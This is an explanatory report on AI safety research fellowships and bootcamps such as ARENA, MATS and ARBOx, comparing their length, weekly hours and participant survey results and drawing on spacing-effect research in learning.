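# Program length and intensity in AI safety research fellowships

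## Program formats, their weeks and their hours

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through short training programs that nonprofits and student groups run outside degree courses. The programs are usually free, and many provide housing or a stipend, but places are scarce. ARENA, a London program that trains research engineers, received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 round and started with 27 participants, about one for every 21 applicants.

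Some AI safety research programs run full-time for two weeks, while others take up one day a week for a few months. Most are bootcamps, research fellowships or part-time programs.

### What participants do in each format

A bootcamp is a full-time taught course of about two to five weeks in which participants work through exercises rather than do original research. At ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), they spend most days programming in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. For the round starting on 5 October 2026, ARENA planned an optional first week on the basics of neural networks. The second week covers transformers (the network design behind current language models) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models). The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, and the fourth covers evaluations, which test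 what a model can and will do. In the last week, participants do a capstone project, a short piece of research that draws on the rest of the course. The organizers send out about eight hours of preparatory work beforehand, and they expect people to attend everything after the optional week because the material is interconnected.

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) teaches a compressed version of the same syllabus in its two-week Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx). Participants have lectures in the morning and pair programming in the afternoon, with short talks at lunch and social events in the evening. They build a small language model from scratch and replicate one or two papers. The 2025 round also lasted two weeks, according to OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*. ML4Good scheduled shorter technical camps, of nine days each, in the UK and France for September and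 October 2026.

A research fellowship usually lasts ten to thirteen full-time weeks, during which participants do original research under a mentor. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) runs one from Berkeley and London, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program and present their results at a closing symposium. Over twelve weeks, a fellow who gets the minimum mentor time spends 12 of 480 working hours with their mentor and most of the rest working alone or with other fellows.

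London AI Safety Research Labs (LASR Labs) places participants in teams of three or four, and each team must submit a paper on one research question. Participants spend "week 0" assessing possible projects and the following twelve weeks on the paper. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) takes up to 15 fellows for ten weeks in Harvard Square and offers one to two hours of mentoring a week.

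A part-time program takes roughly 5 to 20 hours a week, and people do it alongside a job or a degree. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs mentees with mentors for three-month remote research projects, and offered more than 130 of them in spring 2026. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a taught course that meets on Saturdays for fourteen weeks.

SPAR is remote and part-time, but remote programs can also be full-time. When ARENA added a virtual version to its early 2024 round, it expected remote participants to take part full time but accepted that they would complete fewer exercises than those in the office. MATS also admits some fellows remotely, depending mainly on the mentor's preference.

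### Length, intensity and total hours

Length, in what follows, means the number of calendar weeks from a program's first day to its last. Intensity means the hours a participant works on the program in a week. Multiplying them gives the total hours:

total hours = length × intensity

Organizers nearly always publish a program's length, but they less often specify its weekly hours. MATS lists 40 hours a week and SPAR lists 5 to 20, but OAISI, LASR Labs and CBAI say only that their programs are full-time, and ARENA's latest call gives no weekly figure. The table below takes full-time to mean 40 hours a week. The best support for that figure is ARENA's early 2024 timetable, which ran from 9am to 5pm on weekdays. For TARA, the table counts each Saturday as eight hours and leaves out any study between Saturdays.

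| Program | Dates | Weeks | Hours a week | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOx (OAISI) | 28 June to 10 July 2026 | 2 | 40 (assumed) | 80 (assumed) |
| ARENA | 5 October to 6 November 2026 | 5, the first optional | 40 (assumed) | 200, or 160 without the first week (assumed) |
| CBAI | 2 February to 10 April 2026 | 10 | 40 (assumed) | 400 (assumed) |
| MATS, autumn | 28 September to 4 December 2026 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
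| MATS, winter | 19 January to 10 April 2027 | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| LASR Labs | 11 January to 9 April 2027 | 13 | 40 (assumed) | 520 (assumed) |
| SPAR | 16 February to 16 May 2026 | 13 | 5 to 20 | 65 to 260 |
| TARA | Saturdays | 14 | 8 (assumed) | 112 (assumed) |

Weeks are rounded to whole numbers, so SPAR's three months (90 days, or 12.9 weeks) count as 13. CBAI gave no year with its dates, but 2026 fits because the program would then start on a Monday and end on a Friday. The autumn cohort's dates come from MATS's *Autumn 2026*, and its 40 hours a week is the figure MATS gives for its fellowship in general.

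TARA is the longest program in the table, at 14 weeks, but it has the second-fewest total hours, with 112, about a fifth of LASR Labs' 520. To match that total, a TARA participant would have to work 37 hours a week (520 ÷ 14). SPAR and LASR Labs both last 13 weeks, but a LASR participant works between two and eight times as many hours as a SPAR mentee.

Whether SPAR takes more or fewer hours than a bootcamp depends on the project. A mentee on a project of 5 hours a week finishes with 65 hours (13 × 5), fewer than a participant spends in two weeks at ARBOx. On a project of 20 hours a week, the total is 260 hours (13 × 20), more than a participant spends in five weeks at ARENA.

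Intensity can also vary within MATS. The program allows exceptionally strong candidates with other serious commitments to reduce their hours to 20 a week, case by case, but still expects them at most organized events. Over twelve weeks, that comes to 240 hours, slightly below the top of SPAR's range. Fellows who need a J-1 visa for the United States can work part-time only if they take part remotely or from the UK.

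Some positions in the table depend on the assumed figures. If ARBOx participants worked 60 hours a week, their total would be 120, more than TARA's 112, but homework between Saturdays would raise TARA's total too, so the order of these two programs is uncertain. Even if TARA's assumed hours were doubled to 224, its total would still be lower than those of the full-time fellowships.

Scheduled hours also differ from the hours people work. A day from 9am to 5pm presumably includes lunch, and subtracting an hour a day would reduce five weeks at ARENA from 200 hours to 175. Participants could also work longer, since ARENA kept its office open around the clock in 2024. A participant from the previous round, commenting under the announcement, put the load at "40+ hours per week". None of these figures includes travel. In summer 2026 ARENA housed its participants 40 minutes from the office, so commuting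 both ways would add about 33 hours over 25 working days.

### How ARENA and MATS have changed length

ARENA's second round ran for six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023, and its organizers wanted participants to be there for at least 240 hours, or 40 hours a week. The next round, in January 2024, lasted four weeks. The organizers had made two decisions after the six-week round that favor a shorter course. They called the round expensive and judged that they could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget. They also decided to drop the separate chapter on training models at scale and move its most important parts elsewhere, because participants had rated the later chapters lower.

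ARENA has advertised a length of "4-5 weeks" since its fourth round, and the calendar has settled at five. The fifth round ran from 28 April to 30 May 2025, the sixth from 1 September to 3 October 2025, and the seventh from 5 January to 6 February 2026. In early 2024 the syllabus had four blocks of five days each: fundamentals, transformers, reinforcement learning and the replication of a paper. The 2026 rounds have a fifth block, on evaluations, which accounts for the extra week. Participants can attend for only four weeks by skipping the fundamentals, but few do. In the eighth round, in May and June 2026, 25 participants attended the optional week and only two did not.

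MATS has switched between ten-week and twelve-week programs. Its winter 2024–25 program (6 January to 14 March 2025) and summer 2025 program (16 June to 22 August 2025) each lasted ten weeks. MATS extended the following winter's program to twelve weeks, and an earlier edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the planned dates as 5 January to 27 March 2026. It kept twelve weeks for summer 2026, went down to ten for autumn 2026, and will return to twelve in January 2027. At MATS's stated intensity, the two extra weeks add 80 hours, which equals the assumed total for ARBOx.

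In its announcements of these cohorts, MATS does not explain why it lengthened the program or why it shortened it in autumn. It says it added the autumn cohort as part of a move to three fellowships a year, meant to expand capacity. The autumn cohort may be shorter because it has to fit between the end of August and the middle of January, although twelve weeks from 28 September would also have fit, ending on 18 December.

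Fellows who stayed on for an extension in 2024 generally told MATS that they had only just started to build momentum on their research during the ten weeks. This may help explain why ten weeks seemed too short, but MATS did not connect it with the later change, and fellows who chose to continue were the most likely to want more time.

### Extensions and longer fellowships

Many fellows work beyond the advertised length on an extension, a further period of funded research after the main program. In 2025 MATS offered the winter cohort four-month extensions, and from summer 2025 it offered six to twelve months. When it opened applications for summer 2026, MATS reported that about three quarters of fellows continue. CBAI offers extensions of up to four months, and about half of its first cohort received funding for one to four months.

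These extensions are longer than the programs they follow. A six-month extension is 26 weeks, or 1,040 hours at an assumed 40 hours a week, more than twice the 480 hours of a twelve-week program at MATS. A fellow who takes the extension therefore commits to roughly nine to fifteen months in all, but only decides to apply once they have a project under way and a mentor who can judge it.

Other fellowships have a longer main program. The Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company Anthropic, and the Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, last roughly four to six months, depending on the round. That is about 17 to 26 weeks, or 680 to 1,040 hours at an assumed 40 hours a week. The lower figure is 160 hours more than the total for LASR Labs, and participants have to set aside the whole period at the outset.

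## What two to five weeks of full-time teaching achieve

Most of the evidence on what people learn at bootcamps comes from ARENA, which surveys its participants before the first day and again on the last. Its four rounds between April 2025 and June 2026 had 110 participants. OAISI teaches part of the same curriculum in two weeks at ARBOx, and comparing the two programs gives some idea of what ARENA's three extra weeks add.

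### A day at ARENA

A typical day at ARENA runs from 10am to 6pm, with lunch at noon and a break at 3:30pm. It starts with a lecture, and participants spend most of the remaining time programming in pairs. This timetable comes from *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an essay by a researcher who took the course and was later a teaching assistant for it.

The pairs work through notebooks, which combine explanations with code for the reader to complete. Most exercises deal with one small concept, and the notebooks include solutions and tests that check the code. When both partners are stuck, they can call a teaching assistant through Slack. At the end of each day, participants fill in a two-minute form about how it went, and ARENA feeds their answers about pair programming into an algorithm that matches them with the partners they work best with.

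The former teaching assistant counts 5.5 to 6.5 hours of work a day. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, by a former participant, gives 6 to 7 hours of pair programming a day. Over the twenty taught days, these ranges give a total of 110 to 140 hours, compared with 160 at 40 hours a week.

The former participant doubts that everyone could concentrate for that long alone. Partners take turns, so each gets some rest, and when one is stuck, the other often knows how to go on. People who study alone will probably get stuck more often and for longer. Besides explaining the material, the pairs and the teaching assistants therefore help participants keep up a high intensity for several weeks. In spring 2025, average daily attendance was 96% and ARENA considered every absence justified, which suggests that most people manage it.

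### The five weeks in order

The optional first week is mainly a refresher. Participants practice with PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and build image-classification networks. They also write their own version of backpropagation, the calculation used to correct a network during training.

In the second week, participants build and train a copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They then look for circuits, the parts of a model that together carry out one task. One exercise reproduces a paper on how GPT-2 completes a sentence in which one person gives something to another. The former participant counted nine days of material for these five days, so everyone has to choose what to work on. The former teaching assistant tried only two of the five large notebooks offered in the last three days, but could later help others with the rest after skimming them.

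The third week covers the theory of reinforcement learning and then two standard algorithms, deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Participants then apply PPO to a language model as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train models to behave as people prefer.

In the fourth week, participants design tests for dangerous or misaligned behavior and use a language model to write more test questions. They run the tests with Inspect, a software library from the UK AI Security Institute. They also build agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. Participants in June 2026 often found these exercises less polished than the earlier ones and wanted quicker feedback on whether their approach was right.

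Participants spend the last week on a capstone project, often replicating a paper, and on career advice. In the eighth round, ARENA also ran a hackathon, which gave participants a second short project.

ARENA taught evaluations before reinforcement learning in 2024 and reversed the order in 2025. It saw no substantial difference in how participants engaged with the two subjects. Participants can probably learn either subject without the other, so a shorter course could leave one out.

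### What participants reported after five weeks

In the eighth round, in May and June 2026, all 26 participants who completed the course rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table gives the average ratings and includes ARENA's questions about specific tasks as well as the general ones.

| Subject or task | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neural network fundamentals** | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
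| **PyTorch** | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| **Interpretability** | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Identifying circuits | 4.3 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Building a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| **Reinforcement learning** | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Understanding core concepts | 4.0 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Building a DQN agent | 3.3 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Implementing RLHF with PPO supplied | 4.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
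| **Evaluations** | 3.7 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Building an agent | 4.5 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

ARENA reports a final interpretability rating of 6.4 in its summary and 6.3 in its detailed results, a difference too small to matter here.

Participants' confidence rose more on specific tasks than in their general ratings, especially in reinforcement learning, with two exceptions. Their confidence in designing an evaluation rose by 3.1 points, less than their general rating for evaluations. Their confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose by only 2.6, but it started at 6.6 out of 10, so it could rise by at most 3.4. By the end, 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves a 10 on that task.

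The two kinds of question probably measure different things. People rate themselves in reinforcement learning as a whole by comparing themselves with an expert, and their idea of what an expert knows grows as they learn, but building a DQN agent is the same task on the last day as on the first. The task ratings are therefore the better guide to what participants learned, although people may be too confident about a task they have done only once, with a partner and an assistant to help.

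### What self-ratings can show

In all four rounds, participants rated themselves more capable in every subject after the course. Their general ratings for interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points each time, so one unusually good cohort cannot explain the gains.

The ratings cannot show how much of the gain is due to ARENA, because there was no comparison group of similar people who answered the same two surveys without attending. If such people had studied alone for the five weeks and raised their average rating in reinforcement learning from 3.0 to 4.5, ARENA's own contribution would be 1.5 points instead of 3.0. Some improvement without ARENA is likely, since people who get through an application form, a coding test and an interview are presumably keen enough to study on their own.

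Participants also answer the second survey on the last day of a free course they have enjoyed, which may make their answers generous. A practical test would address this bias, but ARENA would still need a comparison group to isolate the course's effect and a later survey to find out how much participants remember after some months.

Participants may also misjudge themselves at the start. In September 2025, some told ARENA that the ratings understated their progress, because they had not known at the outset how much they had to learn. ARENA asked participants in the next two rounds how accurate their first ratings had been. In January 2026, roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low or about right. In the eighth round, in June 2026, most said about right, a significant minority said too low, and only two said too high. A first rating that is too low makes the gain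 look larger than it was, so correcting the first ratings would probably reduce the eighth round's average gain.

### How much time the teaching saves

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level on their own. This estimated self-study time is the closest thing in its reports to a comparison group, although participants only imagine the alternative. In the eighth round, the average was 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations:

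2.6 + 2.4 + 3.3 + 1.3 = 9.6 weeks

ARENA covers this material in four weeks. By participants' own estimate, learning it alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, or 2.4 times as long. These figures exclude the week-long capstone project. If the capstone would also take a week alone, the ratio for the whole course is 2.1 (10.6 ÷ 5).

The time saved varied widely by subject. The week on reinforcement learning saved participants 2.3 weeks, but the week on evaluations saved only 0.3, or a day and a half. The ratio for the other three taught weeks was 2.8 (8.3 ÷ 3).

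The estimates for the three previous rounds follow a similar pattern:

| Estimated self-study time, in weeks | Spring 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
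| Total divided by four taught weeks | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Evaluations had the lowest estimate in every round, tied with the fundamentals in January 2026. Participants in the eighth round felt they could have learned much of this material on their own, but they also reported a larger general gain in evaluations than in any other subject. These findings are compatible because people can learn a lot about evaluations in a week, but they need a course less to do so than they do for other subjects.

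The estimate for transformers and interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks in January 2026 to 2.4 in June, even though ARENA had added new material. ARENA notes the drop but does not explain it. Some participants reported getting through only about half of that week's exercises, and they may have estimated the time for only that half. AI tools that explain code may also have made self-study faster, but if that were the main reason, the estimate for reinforcement learning should have fallen too, and it rose from 3.0 to 3.3 weeks.

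All these figures depend on what participants understood by a week of self-study, which ARENA's reports do not define. If they assumed they would study for as many hours a week as they did at ARENA, the ratio would stay at 2.4. At 20 hours a week, 9.6 weeks of self-study would be 192 hours, or 1.4 to 1.7 times the 110 to 140 hours of work in ARENA's taught weeks.

However, the main benefit may be getting through the material at all, rather than getting through it faster. One participant in the eighth round thought ARENA had not taught the material much faster than self-study would have, but had provided "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of it alone. The estimates hold only if people finish what they start. For someone who would have given up self-study in the second week, four taught weeks replace two weeks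 of partial learning rather than 9.6 weeks of complete learning.

The former participant's guide to self-study recommends a test for people who are unsure whether they would finish. The test is to do enough of the preparatory exercises to move on, then the day on image networks and, for more certainty, the day on transformers, and to time each part. The guide also suggests leaving out much of the material. Everyone at ARENA has to cover roughly the same exercises so that they can work in pairs and the assistants can prepare, but a person studying alone can skip whatever they do not need.

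### What participants thought of the length

Most participants are satisfied with five weeks. Since spring 2025, more people have called the course too short than too long:

| Round | Participants | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| September 2025 | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| January 2026 | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| All four | 110 | 21 | 4 |

In September 2025, those who wanted a longer course asked for a second week of interpretability and more time for the capstone. In January 2026, they mainly felt there was more they would have enjoyed learning. In June 2026, their reasons were about pace, such as wanting time to consolidate. Some people in all three rounds asked for a longer capstone. ARENA considered changing the structure after the September round but decided to keep the course at five weeks.

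These verdicts are weak evidence about which length is best. Everyone who answered had applied for a course of four to five weeks and found the time for it, so the survey missed people who could not get away for that long. ARENA also pays for housing and food, and participants would have paid no fees or rent for another week, so they had little reason to weigh the benefit of a longer course against its price.

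### Cutting the course to two weeks

ARBOx has ten working days, 40% of ARENA's 25. The former teaching assistant, who also taught at ARBOx, gives the schedule of its second round, ARBOx2:

| Day | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image networks | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Transformers | Reinforcement learning |
| 3 | Induction circuits | Project |
| 4 | The circuit for completing a sentence with the right name | Project |
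| 5 | Another interpretability notebook | Project |

An induction circuit lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The former teaching assistant could not remember the fifth day's topic but thought it was probably sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

ARBOx cuts some parts of ARENA more than others. It keeps four of the five days on transformers and interpretability, three of the five project days, two of the five days on reinforcement learning, and one of the five days on fundamentals. It drops evaluations, which ARENA's participants thought they could most easily learn alone. Evaluations are also the least popular part of ARENA, the favorite of only nine of the 110 participants. Several of those who criticized the evaluations week in June 2026 still wanted ARENA to keep it.

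The emphasis on interpretability fits the applicants OAISI wants. For its summer 2025 round, it looked for people who were new to mechanistic interpretability but knew the basics of linear algebra, Python and AI safety. It expected graduate students and working professionals to fit best but also considered strong undergraduates.

CBAI scheduled a three-week bootcamp called CAMBRIA in New York for 6 to 24 July 2026, according to the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, a website that lists AI safety events. CAMBRIA, too, is adapted from ARENA's curriculum, and it focuses on interpretability and reinforcement learning.

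The former teaching assistant recommends ARBOx over ARENA because participants get a high percentage of the value in 40% of the time. The assistant argues that many of the notebooks contain far more than anyone can do in a day, and that people can get most of the benefit without finishing them. The assistant also argues that most of the course's value lies in a minority of the notebooks, so strong participants could skim the others. The only omission the assistant considers serious is an exercise from the evaluations week in which participants think through how their work could reduce risks from AI.

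Another former ARENA participant, who later completed MATS, went further in a comment under the essay. They thought one week could cover most of the really valuable material, mainly the lessons on how transformers work and some of those on interpretability.

ARENA's self-study estimates offer a rough check on the claim. If every day within a subject saves the same amount of time, the seven taught days at ARBOx replace about 3.8 weeks of self-study:

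1 × (2.6 ÷ 5) + 4 × (2.4 ÷ 5) + 2 × (3.3 ÷ 5) = 3.76 weeks

That is 39% of ARENA's 9.6 weeks, in 35% of its taught days (7 of 20). ARBOx therefore saves only slightly more time per taught day than ARENA. It can provide a high percentage of ARENA's value only if the days it keeps teach more important things than the days it drops. This may well be true of the day on transformers, which both former participants single out, but the estimates cannot confirm it.

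### Value per week and the value of the extra weeks

James Lester, who has worked on admissions, strategy and evaluation for ARBOx, accepted much of this argument in his reply. He agreed that a minority of the notebooks provide most of the value and that many participants get more than 40% of ARENA's value in 40% of the time. He also considers efficiency very important for many attendees. For example, a two-week course, unlike a five-week one, fits between New Year and the start of the Oxford term.

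But he pointed out that gain per week is the wrong measure for people who have more time. They would usually learn faster from five weeks of ARENA followed by a few short research projects than from two weeks of ARBOx, three weeks of something unspecified and the same projects. The relevant comparison for them is between the extra three weeks at ARENA and whatever else they would do in that time.

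An example with invented numbers shows how average and marginal value differ. Suppose five weeks at ARENA are worth 100 points to someone and two weeks at ARBOx are worth 60. The average value is 20 points a week at ARENA (100 ÷ 5) and 30 at ARBOx (60 ÷ 2), so ARBOx looks better. The marginal value is what the three extra weeks add, which is 40 points, or about 13 a week.

If the person would otherwise spend those three weeks on something worth 10 points a week, ARBOx and the alternative total 90 points (60 + 30), so ARENA is the better choice despite its lower average. If the alternative is worth 20 points a week, the total is 120 (60 + 60), and ARBOx is better. The two options are equal when the alternative is worth about 13 points a week.

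The answer also depends on how much of ARENA's value ARBOx provides. If ARBOx provided 80 points instead of 60, the extra three weeks would add only 20, and any alternative worth more than 7 points a week would be better. Nobody has measured this share, and it probably differs from person to person. Someone who already knows how transformers work would lose more from the cuts to reinforcement learning and evaluations than they would gain from the days ARBOx keeps.

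For organizers, the average per week can be the right measure. If they have an office and teaching staff for ten weeks, they could run two five-week courses or five two-week courses. With the same invented numbers, each place would produce 200 points over the two longer courses (2 × 100) and 300 over the five shorter ones (5 × 60). These totals don't account for the work of selecting and housing more people, and the higher one depends on having enough good applicants to fill the extra courses.

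Lester gave one reason why the first weeks might be worth more than later ones. Based on surveys and private conversations, he thinks much of ARBOx's value comes from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, and he expects these to grow less than proportionally with the number of weeks. ARENA's surveys support the claim about where the value comes from. In June 2026, ARENA asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained and counted 39 separate benefits in their answers. Of these, 21 (54%) were connections, confidence or career prospects rather than technical skills and knowledge. The share was 70% in January 2026 and 76% in September 2025, but those figures also include capstone projects. It is unclear whether people gain most of these benefits in the first two weeks, as connections in particular could take longer.

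ARBOx2 participants were about as satisfied with their course's length as ARENA participants are with theirs. Of the 19 who answered the ARBOx2 survey, 14 were happy with the length, five would have liked a longer course and nobody wanted a shorter one. So 26% wanted more time after two weeks, compared with 19% after five weeks across ARENA's four rounds. People seem to choose a course that fits their calendar and then judge it by what they expected. If one length were ideal for everyone, the difference between courses of such different lengths would probably be much bigger.

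### Replacing the lessons with research sprints

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, the former teaching assistant suggests keeping the course the same length but replacing the notebooks with four one-week research projects, or sprints. The first would be on interpretability and the second on evaluations. In the third, participants would fine-tune models, for instance to create "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. In the fourth, they would choose a topic or contribute to open-source software.

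An optional week beforehand would cover everyday research skills, such as setting up computing infrastructure, estimating how much hardware an experiment needs, programming with AI assistants and managing a project. Applicants would need to already know the content of ARENA's notebooks and would take a test on it. Current participants in programs such as MATS could mentor the sprints, which would give them a week's practice at mentoring.

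The argument for the change is that ARENA teaches the wrong skills. Its exercises are small and self-contained and have correct answers, whereas researchers have to decide which experiment to run and how to interpret an unclear result. The participant who went on to MATS agreed, saying the exercises had done little to improve their research. They thought that AI agents can now handle many of the programming details that fill the notebooks, but that researchers still need good judgment about questions and experiments. Some participants in the eighth round seem to have noticed a similar gap, since programming with AI agents was among their most common requests for new topics.

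The former teaching assistant also argues that ARENA helps people get into other programs mainly because admission marks them as promising, and less because of what they learn there. As evidence, they note that many participants had already done AI safety research before they came, and that at least four people who had taken only the two-week course at ARBOx went on to selective fellowships, one at Anthropic, two at LASR Labs and one at MATS. They argue that these four would probably have had a good chance without ARBOx, and that if ARBOx did help them, it is unclear what three more weeks at ARENA would have added.

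James Hindmarch, ARENA's program lead, replied that signaling is part of the value of any good program, but that neither observation shows that it is the main part. The success of ARBOx participants could equally mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. He also pointed to ARENA's surveys, in which participants report improving at concrete research tasks, and to an unpublished comparison of borderline applicants. He conceded that signaling could also explain the result of that comparison.

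Four successful participants are weak evidence for either reading, especially when we don't know how many others applied to such fellowships and failed. Some participants did have earlier research experience (eight of the 26 in the eighth round had worked or done research in AI safety), but experienced people can still have gaps in their technical skills. Lester found in ARBOx's survey data that participants with more research experience did not find the course less useful for their technical skills, although he warned that too many other factors could affect the comparison. ARBOx participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether the course had helped them develop technical skills, a much higher score than they gave to statements about signaling. However, people may be reluctant to say they value a course for its prestige, and they may not know how selection committees read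 their applications.

Another commenter argued that someone who takes ARENA after MATS gains no extra signal from it, so coming suggests they want the skills. The former teaching assistant replied that ARENA would be a poor use of that person's time and could even count against them, because selection committees might wonder why they still needed it.

The practical objections concern who would attend. Hindmarch liked research sprints as a separate program and expected them to be more effective than the current course for people who already knew the notebooks. But people generally struggle to work through the notebooks alone, so he thought it would be hard to find enough applicants. One commenter calculated that a disciplined person who spent a day every two weeks on a notebook would need most of a year to qualify. The former teaching assistant answered that nobody has to complete every notebook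 and that most ARENA participants could do good research sprints without taking the course first.

The eighth round gives some support to both. Some participants had research experience, but on average they rated their skills in interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations at only 3.0 to 3.7 before the course, and nearly all of them attended the optional week on the fundamentals. A program that required knowledge of the notebooks would have started at too advanced a level for most of that cohort.

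One-week sprints might also leave little time for research. A commenter expected participants to be rusty in at least some of the subjects and to spend hours on software problems. They thought organizers would have to prepare projects of about 20 to 30 hours with clear goals, and would still need teaching assistants. A week at ARENA has 27.5 to 32.5 working hours, at 5.5 to 6.5 hours a day, so a 30-hour project would leave almost no time to catch up on the background. The commenter therefore saw the sprints as a follow-up to ARENA, as did Lester.

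Hindmarch added that the field already has many research programs and fewer that teach technical skills, so replacing ARENA could leave a gap even if sprints were better for some people. Adding sprints elsewhere would avoid this. The former teaching assistant came to agree that the number of teaching assistants was not decisive, and never disputed that people are better off with ARENA than without it. The two sides still disagree about whether participants would gain more from four weeks of sprints, and both acknowledge that this is hard to measure. A fair trial would have to admit people who could manage either format, randomly assign them to one, and compare their research some months later.

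## What experiments on learning say about concentrated and spaced practice

People usually remember material longer if they study it over several sessions than if they do the same amount of study at once. Psychologists call this the spacing effect and have studied it since the 1880s. It seems to favor weekly courses such as TARA over concentrated ones such as bootcamps.

A schedule can affect how well people perform on the last day, how much they remember months later, and whether they finish. Changes that improve one of these may worsen another. ARENA's end-of-course ratings cover only the last day.

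### How long to wait before reviewing

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined 317 experiments on how well people recall words, facts and other verbal material. In 271 comparisons, people recalled on average 47.3% of what they had studied on separate occasions and 36.7% of what they had studied in one go. However, "in one go" meant with a break of less than a second, so by that standard every training program uses spaced practice.

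The comparisons between shorter and longer gaps are more useful for planning a course. When the test came 2 to 28 days after the last study session, lengthening the gap between sessions by a day raised recall by an average of 10.3 percentage points, while lengthening it by 1 to 15 minutes added only 1.5 points. For tests at least a month later, 2 to 28 extra days between sessions added 9 points, but 29 to 84 extra days made almost no difference. Only 4% of the comparisons had a test that late, so there is little data to support these long-term results.

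The same five researchers then ran a large online experiment to address this. In *Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008), they taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). Participants practiced until they had answered every question correctly once. After a gap of up to 105 days, they went through all the questions twice more and saw the correct answers. They took the final test 7 to 350 days after this review. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 26 combinations of gap and test delay.

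| Time from review to test | Best gap among those tested | Estimated best gap | Gain in recall over reviewing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 3 days | 10% |
| 35 days | 11 days | 8 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 21 days | 12 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 21 days | 27 days | 77% |

The best gap between study sessions depends on how long people need to remember the material. A gap of a week is close to ideal for a test five weeks later, but about four weeks is better for a test after a year. A one-day gap, as between consecutive days at a bootcamp, is too short for either. A gap that is too long also reduces recall, but much less than one that is too short. The gains from spacing compare recall at the best gap tested with recall at a gap of about three minutes.

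The researchers fitted a formula to the results that separates immediate performance from forgetting:

recall = A × (bt + 1)^−R

Here t is the number of days since the review, A is recall immediately after it, R is the rate of forgetting and b is a constant. With the fitted values, lengthening the gap from zero to 21 days lowers A from 100% to about 93%, but it also lowers R from 2.1 to 1.0. People who wait three weeks before reviewing do slightly worse on the day of the review and then forget much more slowly. Cepeda and colleagues warn that cramming study into a short period can produce "misleadingly high levels of immediate mastery", which is a reason to be cautious about any test or survey on the last day of a bootcamp.

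Their example of poor practice is a course that confines each topic to a single week. ARENA does this with reinforcement learning and evaluations, although participants may return to either in their capstone project. A weekly course has the same fault if it covers a new topic every Saturday and never returns to earlier ones, because participants get no spaced practice on any topic even though the course runs for longer.

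### Teaching a practical skill in one day or four weeks

Facts are only a small part of what people learn at a bootcamp. Moulton, Dubrowski and colleagues (2006), in *Teaching Surgical Skills*, tested spacing on a difficult practical skill, sewing together the ends of tiny blood vessels under a microscope. They randomly assigned 38 junior surgical residents to take four training sessions either all in one day or weekly over four weeks. Both groups had 330 minutes of training, including 155 of hands-on practice. The residents started on synthetic tissue and moved on to plastic tubes and turkey arteries.

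At the end of the last session, the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure. A month later, the weekly group completed a standard stitching exercise faster, made fewer hand movements and received higher overall ratings from experts who did not know which training each resident had taken. The groups did not differ significantly on a detailed checklist or in the quality of the finished stitches.

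The residents then operated on the aorta of a live, anesthetized rat, a harder task that none of the sessions had included. The weekly group did better on all four expert assessments but was no faster. Three of the 19 residents in the one-day group tore the aorta beyond repair, compared with none of the 19 in the weekly group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

A survey on the last day would not have detected any benefit from spacing. Nobody dropped out of either group, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer course makes people more likely to quit.

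Other surgical trials also support spaced practice. Qstream's *Can the spacing effect improve the acquisition and long-term retention*, a training company's summary, describes a 2017 review that found only 11 randomized trials on the subject. The reviewers concluded that spacing sessions improves long-term retention. Spruit (2014), who studied training in keyhole surgery, notes that estimates of the effect's size vary with the setting and task complexity.

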